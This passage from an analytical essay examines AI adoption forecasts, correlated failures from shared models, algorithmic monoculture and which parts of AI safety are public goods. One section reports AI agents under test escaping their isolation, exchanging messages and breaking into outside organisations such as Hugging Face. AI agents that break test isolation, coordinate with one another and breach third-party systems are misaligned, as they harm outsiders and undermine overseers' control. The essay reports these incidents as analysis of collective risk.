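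Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that restrictions can delay the spread of an AI ability by a few months at most. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because making them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI, however, are public knowledge, and developers of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are only months behind the leading companies. To keep an ability scarce for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and license new releases. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, which it eventually gave up.

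If they are right about the gap, the best model could always be restricted, even though no particular ability stays restricted for long. Suppose a company restricts a new model in January and a free model matches it in July. The first model's abilities were scarce for only six months, but by July the company may have a stronger model to restrict.

### Modest impact, or an investment bust

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he started from the finding that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He assumed that it would be worth using AI for 23% of those within a decade, and that it would cut their cost by about 14.4%:

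20% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The method is sound for savings on work that people already do, but the inputs are old. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots and coding assistants. Doubling both the share of tasks worth automating and the savings would quadruple the result to about 2.6%. That is still far below the Goldman Sachs forecast that Wyonch compares with Acemoglu's estimate, in which AI adds 1.5% a year to output per hour, or about 16% over a decade. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out the further inventions that made earlier general-purpose technologies so valuable.

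Some sceptics, such as Bhide in *AI addicts won't make better workers*, now go further and argue that wider use of AI could reduce output per worker, because people obey confident answers that turn out wrong or spend longer checking them than an ordinary search would have taken. Bhide relies mainly on his own experience with chatbots and on the decline in Google's results. The customer-support experiment, which found a clear gain from AI, is better evidence, although it covers only one kind of job.

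AI investment could also collapse, since a useful technology can still lose investors a lot of money. Wyonch reports that five large technology companies made about $342 billion in capital investments in 2025, 62% more than the year before. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* reports that more than $680 billion in debt was issued for advanced computing by October 2026, five times the 2023 total, and attributes the figure to the Federal Reserve. The Centre for Future Generations sees signs of a bubble in inflated valuations and in companies that call ordinary products "AI", but notes that the leading companies have substantial revenue.

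Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and progress slowed for years both times. When internet shares crashed in 2000, people kept using the internet. An AI investment bust now would probably have some of both effects. Companies might train fewer new models, because training depends on fresh investment, but customers could keep using existing ones.

### What would tell the forecasts apart

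The share of working hours that people spend using AI would be more informative than the share of firms that use it. If AI spreads slowly, the share of hours should rise gradually for many years. Under the rapid forecast, it should multiply within two or three years, even in old firms that haven't reorganised. If it levels off at a few per cent while models keep improving, the modest forecast looks more plausible.

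An industry with old equipment and strict rules is probably the best test of the forecast that AI will spread rapidly. Fast adoption by software companies is consistent with every forecast, since they have the least to rearrange. If hospitals or electricity suppliers went from trying out agents to relying on them within a couple of years, it would be hard to argue that the speed of adoption depends on how quickly organisations can change.

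The relevant measure for restricted access is how long a freely downloadable model takes to match a restricted one. If that gap grew from months to years, it would be strong evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's view. They have also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Those predictions are usefully specific, but they concern what AI can do and offer little evidence about how fast it will spread.

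Spending on data centres is a poor guide by itself to how far AI will spread. Investment could fall because customers don't want AI, or because companies built too much too soon. If the hours people spend using AI at work kept rising after a crash, AI would look more like the internet after the 2000 crash than like a failed technology.

### What each forecast means for collective safety

If AI spreads slowly, people have time to learn from small failures before much of the economy depends on it. Insurers and engineers had decades to set up electrical safety bodies while factories were still converting to electricity. But that time has to be used, and Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the US federal government hasn't acted even on measures that both they and *AI 2027* support, such as audits and legal protection for researchers who test AI systems.

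Slow diffusion also gives less protection against deliberate attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out, and a hospital that has never bought any AI can lose its records as a result. Samuelson's sum for defences against such attacks therefore includes the benefits to everyone exposed, whether or not they use AI. Severe harm could occur while adoption is still low, so the case for paying for these defences collectively doesn't depend on AI becoming ubiquitous.

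Restricted access would concentrate responsibility in the few companies that hold the strongest models. Collective action would be easier in that governments would have fewer companies to supervise and the companies would have fewer partners to bargain with. But outsiders would have less opportunity to check what the models can do. If free models catch up within months, the main benefit of restriction would be a head start for defenders. Schools, small hospitals and local governments may get little from it unless somebody gives them access or does the defensive work for them.

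Rapid spread would leave the least time to create institutions, so the useful ones would have to exist beforehand. Even people who think rapid spread is unlikely therefore have a reason to prepare, since being caught unprepared may leave them no chance to catch up, while preparing for rapid spread that doesn't happen means having spent some money early. This argument is stronger for cheap preparations, such as training evaluators or protecting hospital networks, than for restricting models, which would deprive people of useful products in the meantime.

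If AI's impact turns out to be modest, fewer people will depend on it and there will be less reason to spend heavily on preventing its failures. The need for defences against misuse would shrink less, because people would still have the models they had already downloaded, even if an investment bust stopped companies from training new ones.

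## Does being everywhere make AI's failures everyone's problem?

Nearly every home in a rich country has a refrigerator, and when one breaks down, its owner loses some food and nobody else is affected. If AI failed in the same way, its safety would mostly concern the people who bought it, however many there were. But refrigerators did once harm people who had never owned one. Until the 1990s, most contained chlorofluorocarbons, gases that leaked out and thinned the ozone layer, which exposed everybody to more ultraviolet radiation.

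AI failures can affect people other than the owner in several ways. A failure may hurt outsiders directly. Many systems may share a component, so that one fault stops them all. Users may also have no alternative when their AI fails. Widespread use makes these more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them, and some can happen while AI is still rare.

### One fault in a thousand hospitals

Suppose a thousand hospitals rely on AI, and each has a 1% chance every year of an AI failure that closes it for a day. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals close in a typical year, and more than 20 close in only one or two years out of a thousand. Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model, and the only possible failure is a single fault in it, which also has a 1% chance of appearing each year. Then all thousand hospitals close on the same day in one year out of 100, on average, and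 none close in the other years.

| | Average closures a year | Chance that all close together in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Every hospital has its own model | 10 | Practically zero |
| Two models, used by 500 hospitals each | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One model for all | 10 | 1 in 100 |

The average is the same in every row, but it doesn't show whether patients have another hospital to go to. Ambulances can go to the other 990 hospitals when ten close, but they have nowhere to go when all 1,000 close. When many systems fail at once because they share a component, it is called *correlated failure*.

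Sharing a model also lets the hospitals pool their money to check it. If better checking cut the chance of a fault from 1% to 0.1%, the average number of closures would fall from ten a year to one. All the hospitals would then close together about once in a thousand years, instead of about ten closing separately each year, and it isn't obvious which is worse for patients.

The best-documented failure of this kind came from security software. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover at most a fifth of it. That estimate doesn't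 include losses to patients and passengers, who hadn't chosen CrowdStrike.

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. The software was far from ubiquitous, but the update did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that other people depend on. An AI model used by such organisations could also cause widespread damage without being ubiquitous.

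### How much do AI systems have in common?

A small number of models underpin AI applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this concentration by searching more than 13,000 public documents for ties between organisations, such as supply deals, investments and partnerships. The best-connected 10% of companies had about 80% of the ties between companies, and their share had tended to rise even as more companies joined the network. But the search started from 36 large model developers, so it was bound to find many ties to them. It also counted ties rather than sales, so a partnership that produced little counted as much as one a bank couldn't operate without.

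The map is more useful for showing indirect dependence. It records, for instance, that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. A bank that has a contract only with IBM might therefore still be affected when OpenAI's models fail. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about British finance, points out that a single firm can't see how many others rely on the same few models, and can't fix the problem with its own controls.

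Buying from different developers helps only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models tended to agree more on their mistakes, even if different companies had built them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

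A standard formula converts correlation into the number of independent opinions that a group is worth:

independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of forecasting agents that ran on the same model, so ten of them were worth only 1.4 independent forecasters. For agents on different models, the correlation was about 0.40, so ten were worth 2.2. Mixing models helped, but much less than the number of brands would suggest. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, when it compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with models from Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Those correlations may be high partly because the models had seen some of the answers in training.

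A serious objection to all these figures is that models may make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, just as two students can both get the hardest exam question wrong without copying. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data and adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

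However, Jo and colleagues had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, the question is counted as hard and the blind spot doesn't show up in the results. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models. They conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right.

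If every model misreads the same rare scan, patients everywhere get the same wrong diagnosis, whether the scan is inherently difficult or the models learned from the same flawed data. The cause does affect the remedy, because a developer could correct flawed data, but a doctor needs to check a scan that is difficult for any model.

### When everyone uses the better algorithm

Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't fail. In their model, two firms choose between a shared algorithm and their own recruiters, who are less accurate but make mistakes independently.

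In a simplified version, two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is much better than the rest. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time, and each firm's recruiter does so 50% of the time. When a list doesn't rank the best applicant first, it ranks them too low to be hired from that list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best applicant.

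| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses its recruiter** | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring the best applicant, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their recruiters. The chance is lower because the firms now rely on a single judgment to spot the best applicant instead of two separate ones.

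How large this loss can get was an open question until *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) proved a limit for a more general version of the model. The best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what firms achieve when each looks after itself. In the example, the best arrangement is one where one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiter. They would then hire the best applicant 85% of the time, compared with 70% when both use the algorithm.

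The result is fairly reassuring, but its proof assumes that the advice is more likely than not to rank any two applicants correctly. If an algorithm systematically misranks them, the loss has no such limit. The result also concerns the quality of hiring, where a firm that chooses badly loses one good employee, and doesn't carry over to failures that close hospitals.

Some individuals can still lose heavily. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues with the first measure, in 2022, of how often systems built from shared components turn away the same people. Kim and colleagues later simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. (Some of them may have been unsuitable for the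 job.)

But when the same researchers let firms keep making offers until they had filled their posts, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, if all the firms used one model. The firms wanted the same people, so those people could choose between several offers. Monoculture in hiring therefore helps some applicants and hurts others, so it is a weaker argument for collective action than the hospital example.

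### Having something else to turn to

A shared fault does less damage if users can switch. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, says that most companies building applications on AI models keep a backup ready with another provider. If so, an outage at one provider wouldn't take down everything built on its models. Firms can also check in advance where they lack a good backup. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that financial firms score models on each ability they need. These scores would show a firm which of its important jobs only one provider can do well enough, and how much worse the next-best model would be.

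A backup AI provider protects better against outages than against mistakes. Two companies' data centres may well fail on different days, but if their models share a weakness, the backup gives the same wrong answer. Backups could also fail during an outage at a large provider, if so many customers switch to its competitors at once that the competitors can't serve them all.

Insurance can't easily cover failures that happen together. An insurer that covered the thousand hospitals would collect enough to pay for ten closures a year. If the hospitals all used one model, that amount would still match the average yearly claims, but in a year when the model failed, the insurer would have to pay a hundred years' worth of claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who made the same point about AI companies, saying that insurers may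 be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price a failure that hits all their customers together.

### Neighbours who take no precautions

Connected firms can endanger one another even if they don't share a model. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies this problem using airlines. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that screens nothing. The second airline's carelessness therefore makes screening a worse investment for the first.

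In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, a disaster costs 1,000 and protection costs 185. A firm without protection has a 20% chance of causing its own disaster and a 10% chance of passing one to its neighbour. Protection removes both risks but doesn't stop a disaster that comes from the neighbour. The table gives a firm's expected cost.

| | Neighbour protects itself | Neighbour doesn't |
|---|---|---|
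| **Firm protects itself** | 185 | 285 |
| **Firm doesn't** | 200 | 280 |

(The last figure is 280 rather than 300 because a second disaster adds nothing to the damage done by the first.)

Protection saves the firm 15 if its neighbour is also protected, but leaves it 5 worse off if the neighbour isn't. Both firms may therefore protect themselves, or neither may, and in either case neither has a reason to change on its own. With the free riding among the five AI companies earlier, each company gained most by letting the others pay. Here a firm is willing to pay as long as its neighbour does, so a rule or a believable promise could be enough to get both to protect themselves. Once they have, little enforcement is needed.

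The problem gets much worse in computer networks, because a virus can infect every machine while a bomb can destroy only one plane. If no other machine on a network of n machines has protection, protecting one is worth:

200 × 0.9^(n − 1)

The figure is 180 with one unprotected neighbour, about 77 with nine, and about 1 with 49. In the airline version, it stays at about 180 however many airlines there are. Kunreuther and Heal call a virus a "public bad" because harming one machine doesn't reduce its ability to harm the next.

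With vaccination, by contrast, you need the vaccine less as more of your neighbours get it, so people are tempted to free-ride. AI security probably includes problems of both kinds, and an agreement that solves one kind may not solve the other.

The model would apply to AI agents that deal directly with other companies' agents. A hospital might test its own agent thoroughly and still suffer when a supplier's untested agent sends it false orders. But the result depends on firms being unable to defend themselves against their neighbours. At the time, only the Israeli airline El Al screened bags transferred from other airlines. A hospital that similarly checked every incoming order would rely much less on its suppliers' precautions.

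### Agents that reached outside their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The evaluation group METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part after exchanging messages, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Their failures were therefore not independent.

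Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The victim was therefore dealing with the breach before OpenAI knew of its likely role.

Tests of AI models affected other organisations in the same way. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Google also disclosed that agents had reached companies during testing. Agents under test in another incident reached the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

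An organisation in this position has to use staff time to find out what the agents saw or changed, even if it doesn't use AI itself. The developers were set back too, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their own work, but those pauses don't compensate the victim.

These incidents are good evidence that AI can harm third parties, but not that ubiquity causes the harm, since the harm came from a few advanced models that their developers were still testing.

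Shared components could still have made the damage much worse. In Cen and colleagues' map, Hugging Face supplies 942 organisations directly or through one intermediary. An attack that altered the models stored there could have reached many companies that had nothing to do with the test.

Wider use of AI could also make such incidents more common, because more companies would run capable agents and some would supervise them badly. The increase is hard to predict from adoption figures, since most firms use weaker or more restricted models than those in these tests.

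## Which parts of AI safety are public goods?

An AI company can spend its safety budget on hiring researchers, testing a new model, making a chatbot more accurate or warning its rivals about an attack. Only some of this work produces public goods, and some of those goods stay public only while the company chooses to share them.

The answer also depends on how broadly people define AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a broad definition that covers all efforts to reduce harm from AI, not just efforts to prevent catastrophes or efforts that use safety engineering methods. If AI safety meant only preventing catastrophes, nearly all its aims would be public goods, because hardly anyone could pay to escape a catastrophe. The broad definition also covers harms such as a tax chatbot giving a customer bad advice, which mostly concerns the customer and the seller.

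### Sorting the parts

| Part of AI safety | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can an owner shut people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of an AI catastrophe | No | No | Public |
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |
| Evaluation methods and standards | No, though test questions can wear out | Yes, by keeping them secret or charging for them | Public if free to all, otherwise club |
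| Incident and threat reports | No | Yes, by showing them only to members | Public if published, otherwise club |
| A product's reliability for its buyer | A little, since each answer takes computing power | Yes, by charging for the product | Club or private |
| Computing power and skilled staff | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Society's ability to withstand attacks | Depends on the defence | Depends on the defence | A mixture of all of these |

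The first row is the clearest case. If safeguards stop somebody from using AI to start a pandemic, everyone who would have caught the disease benefits, including people who have never used AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, they put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more if companies and governments carried on as usual. But the survey counted $100 billion in losses, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, as a catastrophe. People who specialise in AI risks may also be unusually worried about them.

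People can produce the absence of a catastrophe only through the other items in the table, much as they produce public health through vaccines and clean water. Several of those items aren't public goods. Blomquist and colleagues likewise distinguish the good itself from the tools for providing it, which may be rival or excludable.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) offers a looser test. It calls robustness a public good because many people benefit, while the costs fall on those who slow down development, restrict their products or pay for standby capacity. But some private goods fit that description too. A firm that trains apprentices pays for training that benefits many later employers, yet each apprentice can work for only one employer at a time. Standby capacity is limited in the same way, since a team of emergency engineers may reassure a thousand hospitals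 but can't do repairs at all of them on the same day.

Published research comes closest to the textbook public good, because any number of developers can use a paper and nobody can take it back. Companies may do too little of it for that reason. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory research has large upfront costs and that its benefits spill over to others, which is the usual argument for public research grants. It also notes that nobody knows how much exploratory research AI safety will need. The argument for grants is weaker for small improvements to a company's own model, which are easier to keep in-house.

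An evaluation's method, its questions and the work of running it are different kinds of goods. The method is non-rival. The questions can become less useful, because a model that has seen them in training may score well without being any safer. Running the test takes staff and computing power that nobody else can use at the same time. A government that publishes a testing method therefore provides a public good, but a small developer may still be unable to afford to run the test.

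Incident reports are also non-rival, since a warning about a new attack can protect every company that reads it. Members-only groups have a good reason to keep such warnings from outsiders, but only until a fix is available. After that, withholding them mostly spares the victim embarrassment and leaves outsiders exposed to the attack.

Markets handle reliability better than any other part of AI safety. A law firm can pay for a model that invents fewer court cases, which gives developers a reason to build one. An invented case that gets through may still harm the firm's clients, but that harm is an externality of an ordinary product.

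Computing power and skilled staff are private goods even when a government pays for them. An engineer who spends Monday testing one model can't test another that day. Governments may still have reason to pay for these goods. A police officer's time is just as limited, and governments pay for it because it helps produce public safety.

### Three layers

Blomquist and colleagues divide the field by subject into technical, knowledge and institutional layers. The technical layer is safe and reliable AI systems and the tools for testing them. They compare this layer to clean air, except that people have to build and maintain it. The knowledge layer is scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it. This understanding becomes more valuable as more people contribute, but most of the expertise sits in a few institutions and regions. The institutional layer includes rules and procedures for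 responding to incidents. Other organisations can copy these freely, but they need scarce specialists to put them into practice.

The layers are a useful reminder that publishing a method doesn't help people who can't apply it, but they are less useful for finding the public goods, because each layer contains several kinds of goods. The technical layer, for instance, includes both a free testing tool and a company's secret safeguards. Comparing reliable AI to clean air is also misleading, because customers can pay for a more reliable model but can't buy cleaner air without their neighbours getting it too.

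International statements differ on which part of AI safety is the public good. Blomquist and colleagues report that a September 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, emphasised technical safety measures. The Manhattan Declaration of the same month emphasised scientific understanding, and another report that year emphasised the ability to govern AI. People who agree that "AI safety is a global public good" may therefore want to fund different things.

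Participants in a workshop on the paper suggested adding human autonomy to the list of public goods. This seems to stretch the term too far. In a review of economist Scott Barrett's book on global public goods, *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) criticises Barrett's argument that human rights belong in the category because people everywhere suffer when they sympathise with victims. If the harm came from knowing about abuses, covering up a massacre would be as good as preventing it. Autonomy is important, but it is not a public good, because a government can protect it for one group and deny it to another.

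### The safety-capability paradox

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Research into how a model works internally can help people find dangerous faults, but it can also help developers build a more powerful model. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" and suggest that it gives companies and states a reason to keep safety advances private.

They think some work is fairly easy to separate from capability, such as tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, and ways to shut a model down or limit who can use it. Alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable models are harder to separate. Evaluation appears on both lists because a simple test for dangerous behaviour reveals little about how to build a better model, but a test that relies on sophisticated AI reasoning may reveal more.

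The paradox makes companies more likely to do safety work but less likely to share it. In the earlier example, the first round of tests cost 10 and was worth 4 to each of the five AI companies. Suppose the tests also show the company that runs them how to build a better model, which is worth 8 to it as long as its rivals don't find out. The company now gains 12 for a cost of 10, so it runs the tests without any help. But it keeps the results secret, and the other four companies miss out on a total of 16. If the law made it publish everything, it would gain only 4 and wouldn't run the tests.

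Companies could sometimes share the safety lesson without the technical details, or give the details only to a trusted intermediary, as Blomquist and colleagues suggest. That would turn some secrets into club goods, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether the secret work was really about safety. The paper warns of "safety-washing", where developers describe advances in capability as safety work.

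### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers can't prevent most misuse by building safe models, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. If safety did depend mainly on the model, a few developers could provide most of this public good.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may just mention an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it has no information about what is behind the link. A model could be sure of refusing every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, most questions that someone making a biological weapon would ask are about ordinary biology. Disinformation doesn't even require falsehoods. Narayanan and Kapoor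 cite research finding that true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

They therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model, close to where the attack would do its damage. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Companies that host models can also look for suspicious accounts, which is easier than judging a single request because an account may have made hundreds.

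Safety engineers have long assessed systems for particular uses. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a self-driving car assessed for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on whether a general-purpose model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb is "upstream", because it comes before anyone has settled on a particular use.

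Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or its surroundings, so blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and they say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. That limit has become more important since 2024. Nobody was misusing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and better isolation during the test might have stopped them before any outside defence had to.

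For misuse, though, the phishing example is convincing, and it shows that much of the public good lies downstream, in society's ability to withstand attacks. Only some downstream defences are public goods. A free list of malicious web addresses is one, but a commercial email filter that uses it is a club good, and a hospital's backup copies of its own records are a private good. Some defences also have other benefits. One reader of the essay pointed out that better ventilation in buildings would protect people from existing viruses as well as any designed with AI.

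Moving defences downstream also changes who has to act. A handful of developers can change how their models behave, but email providers, hospitals and millions of other organisations would have to maintain the defences outside the models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this puts a large burden on the rest of society. They think developers should morally bear part of it, but they know of no legal tool that would make them do so.

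### How contributions combine

Whose effort improves a public good depends on how people's efforts combine. If a city's safety depends on the total work put into its wall, anyone can help by adding a few bricks. If attackers will come over the lowest stretch, only work on that stretch helps. If the city has several walls, one behind another, the highest may be the only one that matters. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) gives this example and applies the three cases to computer systems.

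The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the theory in 1983. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original article, gives the second of these formulas:

Summed good: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Weakest-link good: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Best-shot good: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here X is the level of the good that everybody gets, and x₁ is the first person's contribution. Suppose three companies contribute 2, 5 and 9. The table shows the level of the good and what happens if one company adds one more unit.

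| Kind of good | Level now | If the lowest contributor adds one | If the middle contributor adds one | If the highest contributor adds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The middle company's extra unit is useful only if the companies' contributions are added together. If the good is weakest-link or best-shot, a rule that made every company spend 10% more on safety would therefore waste much of the money.

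These contributions might also change once each company saw what the others were doing. Suppose instead that 2, 5 and 9 are the numbers of units each company would pay for if it were the only one paying. In Varian's model, where every unit costs a company the same amount, the third company pays for all 9 units of a summed good. The other two already have more than they would have paid for alone, so they contribute nothing and the total is 9 instead of 16.

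With a weakest-link good, the first company won't go above 2, so the others would waste money by doing so. All three might contribute 2, but they might also stay at a lower level, because no company gains by raising its contribution alone. Even if all three contribute 2, the second and third companies would prefer a higher level, which they can get only by helping the first company do more, for example by paying for its tests.

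Varian expects the third company to supply a best-shot good by itself, as it does with a summed one. But if the second company has already provided 5 units, the third may settle for those. To reach 9, it would have to pay for all nine units itself, because the second company's 5 would not count toward them.

Experiments suggest that people free-ride more on some kinds of public goods than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in turn and found the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot ones. This makes sense, because you can't rely on somebody else's extra effort when the lowest contribution decides the outcome. But safety can be low even when there is little free riding, because a weakest-link good stays low if one contributor can't contribute more or doesn't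 care.

The number of contributors also matters. Suppose each AI developer has an independent 10% chance of skipping an essential safety test. The chance that at least one skips it is 41% with five developers and 88% with 20. If each developer also has an independent 10% chance of solving a research problem that only one of them needs to solve, the same increase in developers raises the chance of a solution from 41% to 88%. Varian similarly finds that, for systems in general, when contributors differ, adding more of them tends to make a summed good more reliable and a weakest-link good less reliable.

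### Which rule fits which part?

The clearest early attempt to apply these ideas to AI is an essay from AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI. It is about "friendly AI", meaning AI that is far more capable than humans, safe, and used for everyone's benefit. The essay uses the categories from *Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007), which include the three above, under slightly different names, and two more. "Mutual restraint" goods depend on countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and "coordination" goods depend on countries doing the same thing, such as using the same standard for measuring time.

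AI Impacts puts the technical problem of controlling such an AI in the best-shot category, alongside deflecting an asteroid. One country could solve it for everyone and might find that worth doing alone. Sharing the benefits fairly requires mutual restraint, since any country that controlled the AI could be tempted to keep them for itself. AI Impacts expects governments to seriously try to solve the technical problem unless they are racing each other. But it assumes that governments will lead AI development, and so far companies have led it.

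The asteroid comparison also leaves out adoption. Deflecting an asteroid requires nothing of anyone else, but a method for making AI safe protects people only where developers use it. Vaccines are a closer comparison. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett explains that the United States alone stood to gain more from a polio vaccine than it cost to develop. Eradicating polio, however, depends on every country. Finding a safety method may likewise be a best-shot good, while getting everyone to use it is closer to a weakest-link one. A large research grant to the best laboratory would help with finding a method but might do nothing to get it adopted.

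| Part of AI safety | Most natural category | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a safety method | Best-shot | Many partial results may add up to a solution |
| Getting developers to use it | Weakest-link | Careless developers of weak models may do little harm |
| Standards for evaluations | Coordination | Writing good ones takes work from many contributors |
| Incident reports | Summed | A tenth report of the same attack adds little |
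| Withstanding attacks | A mixture | Some defences help only their owner |

Whether discovery is a best-shot good depends on the kind of solution. Blomquist and colleagues put fundamental advances in this category, including ways to prove mathematically that software will behave as intended. One team might well develop such a proof technique. But if safety improves through hundreds of small fixes, research is closer to a summed good, and spreading money across many laboratories makes more sense.

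Preventing misuse is the usual example of a weakest-link good. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says that "we're only as safe as the most vulnerable model", and calls for every advanced system to get the same scrutiny. This is plausible when attackers can choose between equally capable models, because they will pick the one with the fewest safeguards. But the weakest-link formula would give a start-up's weak chatbot as much weight as the most capable model in the world. Anomaly makes a similar point that countries can slow climate change without Monaco's help, because Monaco emits so little. A better rule would judge safety by the weakest safeguards among models capable of serious harm. Fewer models belong to that group, though it grows as cheaper models become more capable.

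Narayanan and Kapoor's argument makes the weakest-link view less convincing for phishing and similar misuse. If a criminal can get a well-protected model to write a useful email, protecting every other model equally well won't stop the attack.

There is also disagreement about how to classify standards. Blomquist and colleagues treat developing them as a summed good, which needs broad participation so that developers can't avoid the standards by moving to a country with laxer rules. In Barrett's categories, standards are a coordination good, which is easier to provide because people want to follow the standard that others follow. That is true of file formats, because people need others to be able to open their files. But a developer may save money by skipping a costly safety test even if everybody else complies. Coordination probably describes agreeing on how to report test results better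 than getting companies to meet a demanding threshold.

How much protection society needs against attacks also depends on the attacker. In another of Varian's models, the attacker and defender each compare the cost of one more unit of effort with what they have at stake. Suppose a unit of defence costs a hospital 1 and it could lose 10, while a unit of attack costs a criminal 2 and he could gain 10. The hospital's cost is a tenth of its stake and the criminal's is a fifth of his, so the hospital does just enough to make him give up. If AI cuts the criminal's cost to 0.5, his falls to a twentieth of his stake, and the hospital has to defend itself as hard as it can. A shared defensive tool could reverse this if it cut the hospital's cost per unit to below 0.5.

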